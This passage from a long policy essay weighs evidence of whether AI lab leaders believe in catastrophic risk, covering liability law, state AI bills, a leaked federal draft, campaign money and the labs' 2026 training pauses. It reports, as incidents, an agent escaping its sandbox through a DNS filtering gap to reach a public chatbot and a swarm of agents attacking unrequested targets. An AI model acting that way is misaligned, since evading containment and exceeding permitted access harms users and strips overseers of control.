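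Either rule can make a selfish company careful, as long as the company can pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay "judgment-proof", because its victims can't collect more than it owns. A lab worth $1 trillion would bear the whole cost of a $500 million accident, but only a tenth of a $10 trillion one. If it killed everyone, it would bear about 1/80,000 of the cost, valuing each life at the $10 million US policymakers use. Liability therefore deters least, relative to the harm, in the cases AI leaders say they fear most. For extinction it adds nothing, since nobody would be left to sue and the owners would already have lost everything.

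When a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence can give it a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986. Suppose an AI lab worth $1 trillion can spend $15 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution prevents $100 billion of harm on average, so the lab ought to take it. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the lab's own average loss by only 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the lab would do better to skip it. Under negligence, the lab owes nothing if it takes the precaution but faces an average loss of $20 billion if it doesn't, so it spends the $15 billion.

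This only works if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been. That is hard to judge for a superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to control one. Lawmakers can instead act before the harm, by requiring insurance or tests, or by letting someone block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, because the incentives aren't aligned.

### California's SB 1047

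In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and be able to shut their models down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

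In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI and Google nevertheless opposed the bill, as did Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not signed the statement. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious support. Musk said that California should probably pass it.

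Altman's position is the hardest to explain, because he had already asked for more than SB 1047 required. In the same month as the statement, he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. SB 1047 required no license. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. The call for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, since he had also been talking about a federal agency. But Congress was nowhere near passing such a law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rule over a state one. Suppose 50 percent of leaders who believed the warnings would have let their company do this, and 90 percent of those who didn't. An observer who started at even odds would then be 36 percent confident that Altman believed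 the warnings.

Google's opposition is weaker evidence of what Hassabis believes, because he runs its AI division and probably doesn't decide what the company lobbies for. Musk could choose his own position, and he endorsed the bill even though it would have covered xAI. However, xAI was then well behind OpenAI, which he was suing, so a law that slowed the leaders might have benefited him. His endorsement also required only a post on X.

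Amodei described Anthropic's part in a long post in December 2026, which appears in full, in Chinese translation, in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that the large companies hated it far more than most legislation. He says he spent hours a day on it for several weeks, drafting alternative versions, writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and trying to persuade the other companies. They decided that even the amended bill was too strict. According to Amodei, one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. Anthropic published its letter of support anyway, and he called the governor.

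Much of this rests on Amodei's word. If it is accurate, he spent a lot of his own time on a bill that would have bound his company, when he could have stayed silent as a small player. But the amendments weakened the bill. An earlier version would have let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the state to focus on companies that had caused actual catastrophes, but the judgment-proof problem is worst in those cases.

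Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. In June 2026 Amodei still held, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. But he thought the risks had become clear enough for government to test frontier models as it does airplanes, and to block the unsafe ones. Someone who believed in the danger all along could have reasoned this way, but so could someone who wanted to delay strict rules until his company was large enough to handle them.

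### Disclosure laws and a liability shield

California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, after Governor Kathy Hochul cut it back.

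Anthropic supported both SB 53 and RAISE. Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53. He says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large company was neutral. He adds that SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic then helped pass the country's strongest law in Illinois. OpenAI asked California to accept companies' federal or European commitments in place of state rules, and it supported RAISE after Hochul amended it.

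Support for these two laws is weak evidence that a leader fears catastrophe, because the laws mostly require what the big labs were already doing. A leader who thought catastrophe impossible could have accepted them for good publicity.

According to press reports in April 2026, OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. As reported, the bill would have protected a developer from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as long as the developer had published its safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so people harmed by a developer's ordinary carelessness would have had no claim.

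If the reports are right, OpenAI's request for a liability shield is slight evidence that its leaders expect large accidents, because a company that thought such disasters impossible would have little use for the protection. To a lab worth $1 trillion, the shield is worth about $100 million if the lab sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous judgment, and $100 billion if it sees a 10 percent chance. A company might also want the shield to discourage weak lawsuits or reassure investors. The request is better evidence about the company's values, because a leader who feared a disaster and cared about the victims would hesitate to remove one of his rivals' few financial reasons to be careful.

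| Bill | Company | What it asked for | What its leader has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | OpenAI | Federal rules instead of the bill | Altman signed the extinction statement and told the Senate he wanted licensing |
| SB 1047 | Google | Rejection | Hassabis signed the extinction statement |
| SB 1047 | Meta | Rejection | Zuckerberg did not sign it |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Amendments, then cautious support | Amodei signed it |
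| SB 1047 | xAI | Passage, according to Musk's own post | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | OpenAI | Federal or European commitments in place of state rules | Altman, 2025: "impressive but manageable" |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Passage, after drafting a stronger version | Amodei, 2025: 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |
| RAISE (New York, 2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Passage as amended, and a federal law | As for SB 53 |
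| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | OpenAI | Passage, according to press reports | Altman, July 2026: AI probably won't kill everyone |
| SB 3444 | Anthropic | Rejection, according to press reports | Amodei, June 2026: accepted a figure of 10–25% |

### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It opposes most AI regulation and started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the fund backed overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind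 RAISE, who lost his race for Congress.

Brockman's donations are good evidence of his own beliefs, because he chose to make them. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone could want one national law instead of fifty state ones, but it's hard to see why they would pay to remove the state laws before a national one existed. Brockman's donations reveal little about Altman's beliefs. Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and their objection is evidence of what they believe.

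Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Hashim and Irwin report that in October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Among newer safety groups, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the safety groups' money.

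A company that could soon be worth $2 trillion can easily afford $20 million, and it might hope to gain influence over the rules. Making an enemy of the government could cost it far more. Amodei says Anthropic's fight for regulation is part of why some federal officials have been hostile to it.

### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page text never mentions the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthropic soon acknowledged the draft.

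Under the draft, outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only Commerce could try to block a model, by asking a federal court in Washington to suspend it for an initial 45 days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

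For someone worried about extinction, $1 billion and 50 casualties are low thresholds. The word "imminent" is the bigger obstacle. If the worst danger comes from later models that today's models help to build, Commerce would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent while there was still time to act.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objected to the draft's provisions on court review and evaluators. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the labs they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research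 group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law that Anthropic had helped to pass. Overriding state laws in this way, called preemption, is common in federal AI proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year preemption in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and their FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on frontier AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. But Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in one way, by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model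 because of catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft preserved states' common law on liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If he is right, victims could still have sued for damages after being harmed. But damages are the remedy that works worst for a catastrophe, and the draft restricted court orders that might prevent one.

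Anthropic had a recent reason to want judges involved. In June, the government used export controls to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Techdirt reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told officials about the jailbreak. Any company might want protection from officials after that, whatever its leader believed about the risk of extinction.

Amodei also defends court review on safety grounds. He argues that agencies tend to be more rigorous when they have to justify their decisions to a court, and often become lax when they can block whatever they like. Mowshowitz thinks that when mistakes might be irreversible, the government has to take a model down first and argue about it later. Amodei may be right about agencies in general, but his argument doesn't explain why the court should weigh a developer's losses and not those of the people the model might kill.

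The draft also gave Commerce no power to set or update standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would have overridden state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Yet Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had just said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. A company that expects change that fast would normally want rules that officials can revise quickly.

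It's less clear how much of this reflects Amodei's own views. He says congressional offices had asked for the text, his staff wrote it quickly, and he never read it, although he takes responsibility for the mistakes. He had read SB 1047 repeatedly, and says he would have read this draft word by word if Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass it. That makes the draft much better evidence about Anthropic's policy team than about Amodei. Still, a leader who thinks federal law is urgent might have read the 37-page draft before his staff took it to Congress.

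### What Amodei asked for in November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators, and the other two would slow AI progress. He wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also opposed any weakening of tort liability. He wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits.

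Amodei's position on liability is the opposite of the reported terms of SB 3444, under which publishing safety reports would have helped protect a company. It fits what Cimino said about the October draft. His position on preemption does not fit that draft, whose wording he admits was too broad. Critics can fairly say that he adopted the stricter line only after a public outcry. But in 2025 he campaigned against an attempt to override state laws without replacing them with a federal law, so at least part of his view predates the leak.

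Amodei is asking for liability based on fault. As the earlier example shows, this can work better than strict liability at deterring a company that can't pay the damages it would owe. But fault-based liability has a weakness that would benefit him. When a technology is new, courts often judge reasonable care by the industry's usual practice, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that set that practice.

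So far Amodei has given up little by making his proposals, because Congress has passed almost nothing. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In his December post, Amodei promised to lobby in person and to judge bills by how well they match his principles. If Congress offers Anthropic a weaker bill that would free it from state laws, rejecting that bill would be far better evidence of his beliefs about risk than the essay.

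### Fear without support, and support without fear

A leader can fear catastrophe and still think a particular bill would do harm, either by slowing careful labs more than careless ones or by failing and discrediting the cause. Amodei thinks something like the second happened with SB 1047. He says safety advocates pushed a bill that was too strong and so helped build the coalition that fought regulation in 2025 and 2026. What an opponent of a bill offers in its place is more informative than the opposition itself. In 2024, Anthropic wrote amendments that would still have bound the company, while OpenAI's alternative was a federal law that didn't exist.

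A leader can also support a bill because it would hurt his competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US labs are calling for safety laws just as cheaper, open-weight Chinese models threaten their business. David Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Anthropic's draft set its threshold for training computation at a tenth of SB 53's, so it would have reached more of these competitors. A leader who sincerely worries about AI risk might want the same change, because developers keep finding ways to get dangerous abilities out of less computation.

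The suspicion that strict rules help the largest AI companies doesn't fit SB 1047 very well, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought the bill. Amodei says he read the economic theory of regulatory capture that year to see whether companies could twist AI rules to their own advantage. He decided that the critics were mostly wrong about AI, though he would probably think so even if they were right.

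Paperwork and audit fees are hardest on small developers, while a power to block dangerous models threatens whichever lab has the most capable models, which in 2026 was often Anthropic. Anthropic's support for a strong blocking power would therefore be hard to explain as an attack on competitors. Amodei has called for such a power since June, but his company's draft made it very hard to use.

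## Promises to stop, and the pauses of 2026

Until Congress gives officials the power to block a dangerous model, a lab will stop only if its own leaders choose to. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in writing to stop in some circumstances. Anthropic withdrew its main promise in February 2026, but by the end of November both companies had paused some of their most advanced work, citing safety.

### What the labs promised

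OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

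A leader who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would find this promise easy to keep, because in the earlier model he would step aside whenever the rival's risk q was lower than his own p. A leader who wanted to win would find it almost impossible. If OpenAI ever honored the clause, that would be better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than any of its pauses.

OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, although *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic in September as winning the race. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough for the promise to apply, and Altman could sincerely think Anthropic is no safer than his own company. The promise was also much easier to make in 2018 than it would be to keep now, when OpenAI is preparing to sell shares.

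Anthropic's promise to pause depended on its own tests. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic would pause if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By late 2024 it had added a wider exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

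OpenAI adopted a similar clause when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't make severe harm meaningfully more likely. It would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

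A leader who believes in the danger could defend these clauses. Once a rival's unprotected model is on sale, a bioterrorist can use it, so stricter filters at OpenAI prevent little harm. But if every lab has such a clause, the others only have to be more careful than the least careful one. The argument is also much weaker when the worry is a model escaping its developer's control, because a second dangerous model adds to the danger from the first.

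### What Anthropic removed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop training when safeguards fall behind. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved many of the strictest safeguards from the first category to the second. Anthropic instead promised to publish a plan of its safety goals and regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in October. It also made a much narrower promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

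Anthropic gave several reasons besides the danger of leaving the field to less careful developers. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped governments would make such safeguards compulsory, but they had not. Some of the strictest safeguards, especially those against well-funded states stealing model weights, were probably more than any one company could manage.

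These are reasonable points, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is worth little if the company drops it before stopping becomes expensive. Still, a leader who never meant to keep the promise had no obvious reason to delete it, since it required nothing of him until it applied and deleting it brought bad publicity. The removal therefore suggests that Anthropic's leaders took the wording seriously and thought they might soon have to obey it. It also suggests that they would rather build with incomplete safeguards than stop alone. That preference reflects their values and their view of rivals, and they could have made the same choice whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 25 percent.

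### OpenAI stops twice

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and that it was slowing work on the model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited Astra's results and a July security incident as its reasons for slowing down.

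OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Constantin reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller jobs tested the new safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to customers two days later with extra safeguards, so the framework delayed the company's most dangerous model by weeks but did not prevent its release.

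The second stop began on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent working on a search task in a closed environment tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to restart the run in which the agent had escaped. It describes this period in *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service for developers continued as usual.

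OpenAI says the halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. This is plausible because an abandoned run wastes chip time that the company could have used or sold. But the same report says that the agent's escape led to a leak of users' images, and that other incidents involved unauthorized access to government websites. After that, almost any chief executive would have stopped, if only for fear of lawsuits. If 90 percent of leaders who believed in catastrophic risk would have halted, and 75 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. An observer who started at even odds would then be only 55 percent confident that Altman believed in the risk.

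A pause would reveal more about executives' beliefs if no accident had forced it. On 28 September, OpenAI moved toward such pauses by arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI follows that rule itself, it will sometimes have to stop a run because the documentation doesn't show that the run is safe, even though nothing has gone wrong.

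### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses and four days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents, acting as what he called a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

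Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier lab, joint limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the first. Training would continue, and he expected progress would "still seem fast". According to Karpf, Altman and Musk responded favorably. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but doesn't have the same trust in the other two.

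Amodei's call was an abrupt change for Anthropic. In August the company had said that it did not need to slow down, as Constantin reported when OpenAI announced its first pause. Less than four weeks later Amodei was urging every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. METR published its investigation of the incident in between, on 26 August, and Amodei cites it, so new information may have changed his mind. But public alarm over Coxon's post also gave him a strong reason to speak, whatever he believed.

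Amodei said he had not asked sooner because the models available in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause, were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. If this was his reasoning, his opposition to a pause in 2023 is weak evidence of how large he thought the danger was. He could have held his 25 percent figure throughout and preferred to wait and pause when it would do more good.

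Karpf objects that Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November. A leader who thinks he has to stay at the front needs money for chips, so the sale is as consistent with a sincere belief in the danger as it is with ambition. The sale does make a long voluntary halt harder to imagine, since the new shareholders have paid for growth.

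### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the main ones. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and would delay it further if necessary. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, a wider hold than the one it placed on Mythos in the spring.

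The last step was a 14-day waiting period after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", during which Anthropic will not use the model for capability research. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step", in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What continued | Reason given |
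|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training jobs and tests | Astra's hacking ability and a July incident |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Services for customers | An agent got round limits on internet access |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Work inside the company | Filters against misuse needed improvement |
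| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | Security of model weights, and alignment |

Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay. If his account is complete, the delay is better evidence of belief in the danger than OpenAI's halts are. If 25 percent of leaders who believed in the danger would delay a major model when nothing had gone wrong, and 10 percent of other leaders would, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5. An observer who began at even odds would then be 71 percent confident that the leader believed in the danger.

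A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that it would be foolish to announce a fake pause so publicly, because somebody inside the company would expose it.

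If there was an even chance that the run would have slipped to January anyway, and 60 percent of leaders of either kind would then have presented the delay as caution, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.2 and the observer's confidence falls from 71 percent to 55 percent. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have begun work, could restore most of the lost confidence by confirming that the company was ready to start the run in November.

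Investors don't seem to have expected the steps to cost Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0", cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. A share price can move for many reasons in one morning, and Amodei couldn't have known in advance whether it would rise or fall. Still, shareholders would have been more likely to sell if they had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay.

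### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But this comparison is valid only if delaying the start of one training run by six weeks delays Anthropic's whole program by six weeks.

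The AI Futures Project thinks the effect is far smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. The delay has so little effect because Anthropic didn't stop the rest of its research. A run that begins in January can use whatever the company's researchers learn in November and December, and the chips set aside for it can do other work until then.

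The 14-day wait could matter more, despite looking shorter, because it would apply repeatedly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model, but measures the delay to artificial superintelligence.

| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
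| 14-day wait, kept up | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait, kept up | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait, kept up | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
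| 60-day wait, kept up | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates for the 14-day wait differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. During each wait, a lab keeps using its previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would make research a quarter faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait sets the lab back 2.8 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the wait sets the lab back 7 days.

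A single wait therefore causes a delay of less than 14 days. But the next model arrives later and has its own wait, so the delays add up over the generations. Five delays of 7 days each would total 35 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure for superintelligence. Counting only to an earlier milestone includes fewer waits and gives a smaller total. All these figures are rough, and Lifland's are medians of wide ranges.

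They also assume that the lab waits for the whole period, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. And a delay at one lab does not postpone the danger for the world if a rival reaches the same point first.

Even 37 days is only about a tenth of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the 60-day wait he wants in law would also fall short of that, since it would gain about four months. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which only models at least nine months old may do or assist AI research, according to *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After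 X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026).

How much Amodei gives up by taking a step is better evidence of his beliefs than how much good the step does. If a wait sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, the company gives up only a few days of its lead, so the low estimates imply both a smaller benefit and weaker evidence of his beliefs. The pretraining delay may be a larger sacrifice, because customers could get the next model weeks later even if research hardly slows.

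Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for every lab. This difference fits a leader who feels trapped by rivals better than one who has accepted the risk. But a leader who expected Congress to do nothing could ask for any number without expecting to have to follow it.

### Offers to stop

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping is very hard to meet. A leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent could still believe safe AI was possible, because the labs might do everything right.

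Amodei's view seems to be of this kind. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, his 25 percent must largely be the chance that companies and governments choose badly, and that chance could rise a lot without triggering his promise.

His promise would also be easy to keep in the one case it covers. The argument for Anthropic's existence is that it builds AI more safely than others would. If nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic has no such advantage, and stopping would sacrifice the company but not its purpose. The 2023 policy tied a pause to test results, but the new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which is what outsiders are trying to find out.

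Altman and Brockman made a similar promise a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal that the labs agree on how far AI may surpass people, and that each lab prove its safeguards work before every increase in capability.

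A week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some sources of ability. The proposal from Altman and Brockman also gives no role to governments and doesn't explain who would enforce the limits. Until somebody fills those gaps, OpenAI gives up nothing by making the proposal, just as Hassabis has so far given up nothing by offering at Davos to join a universal pause.

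Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how one lab could back such an offer with a sacrifice. The lab stops capability research first, on its own terms, moves the researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. At worst it loses the weeks it spent waiting. Irving also doubts that a promise to stop once rivals do is any easier for a company to carry out, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

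No lab has paused and made its return to work depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI's pause in August came closest, but OpenAI stopped to repair its own safeguards and set no such condition. Anthropic replied that it had no need to slow down. Amodei attributes the lack of an agreement to the legal difficulty, for companies without government support, of some useful kinds of coordination. That is a fair reason for not signing a joint limit, but a lab doesn't need an agreement to stop for a month.

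*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by frontier-lab employees, asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained the request in a comment under the statement: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

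Signing is easy, but a request for tools to verify a pause is slight evidence about the executives who signed it. A leader can now say that he would stop if the others did, and nobody can check whether they have. With such tools, the others could show that they had stopped, and he would have to keep his word. A leader who privately planned to keep building regardless would have some reason not to ask for the tools, though he might sign anyway if he expected the government to take years to produce them.

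## Company structures meant to restrain their founders

A leader who doubts he would keep a promise to stop can give someone else the power to stop him. OpenAI and Anthropic created bodies that could overrule their chief executives. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for something similar, and xAI briefly took on a legal duty to consider the public good.

### Why people tie themselves down

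In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He knows that for a while he will want something disastrous, so he makes sure in advance that he can't get it. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

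The economist Thomas Schelling showed that binding yourself can change what other people believe. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling later described a Denver clinic where a cocaine user could write a letter confessing his habit and leave it with the staff, who would send it if he failed a random drug test. One doctor addressed his letter to the state medical board and asked it to take away his license.

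That letter is good evidence that the doctor meant to quit, because he stood to lose his career, he couldn't easily take the letter back, and the clinic decided whether to send it. It would have been weak evidence if he had kept it in his own desk, since he could then have chosen not to send it.

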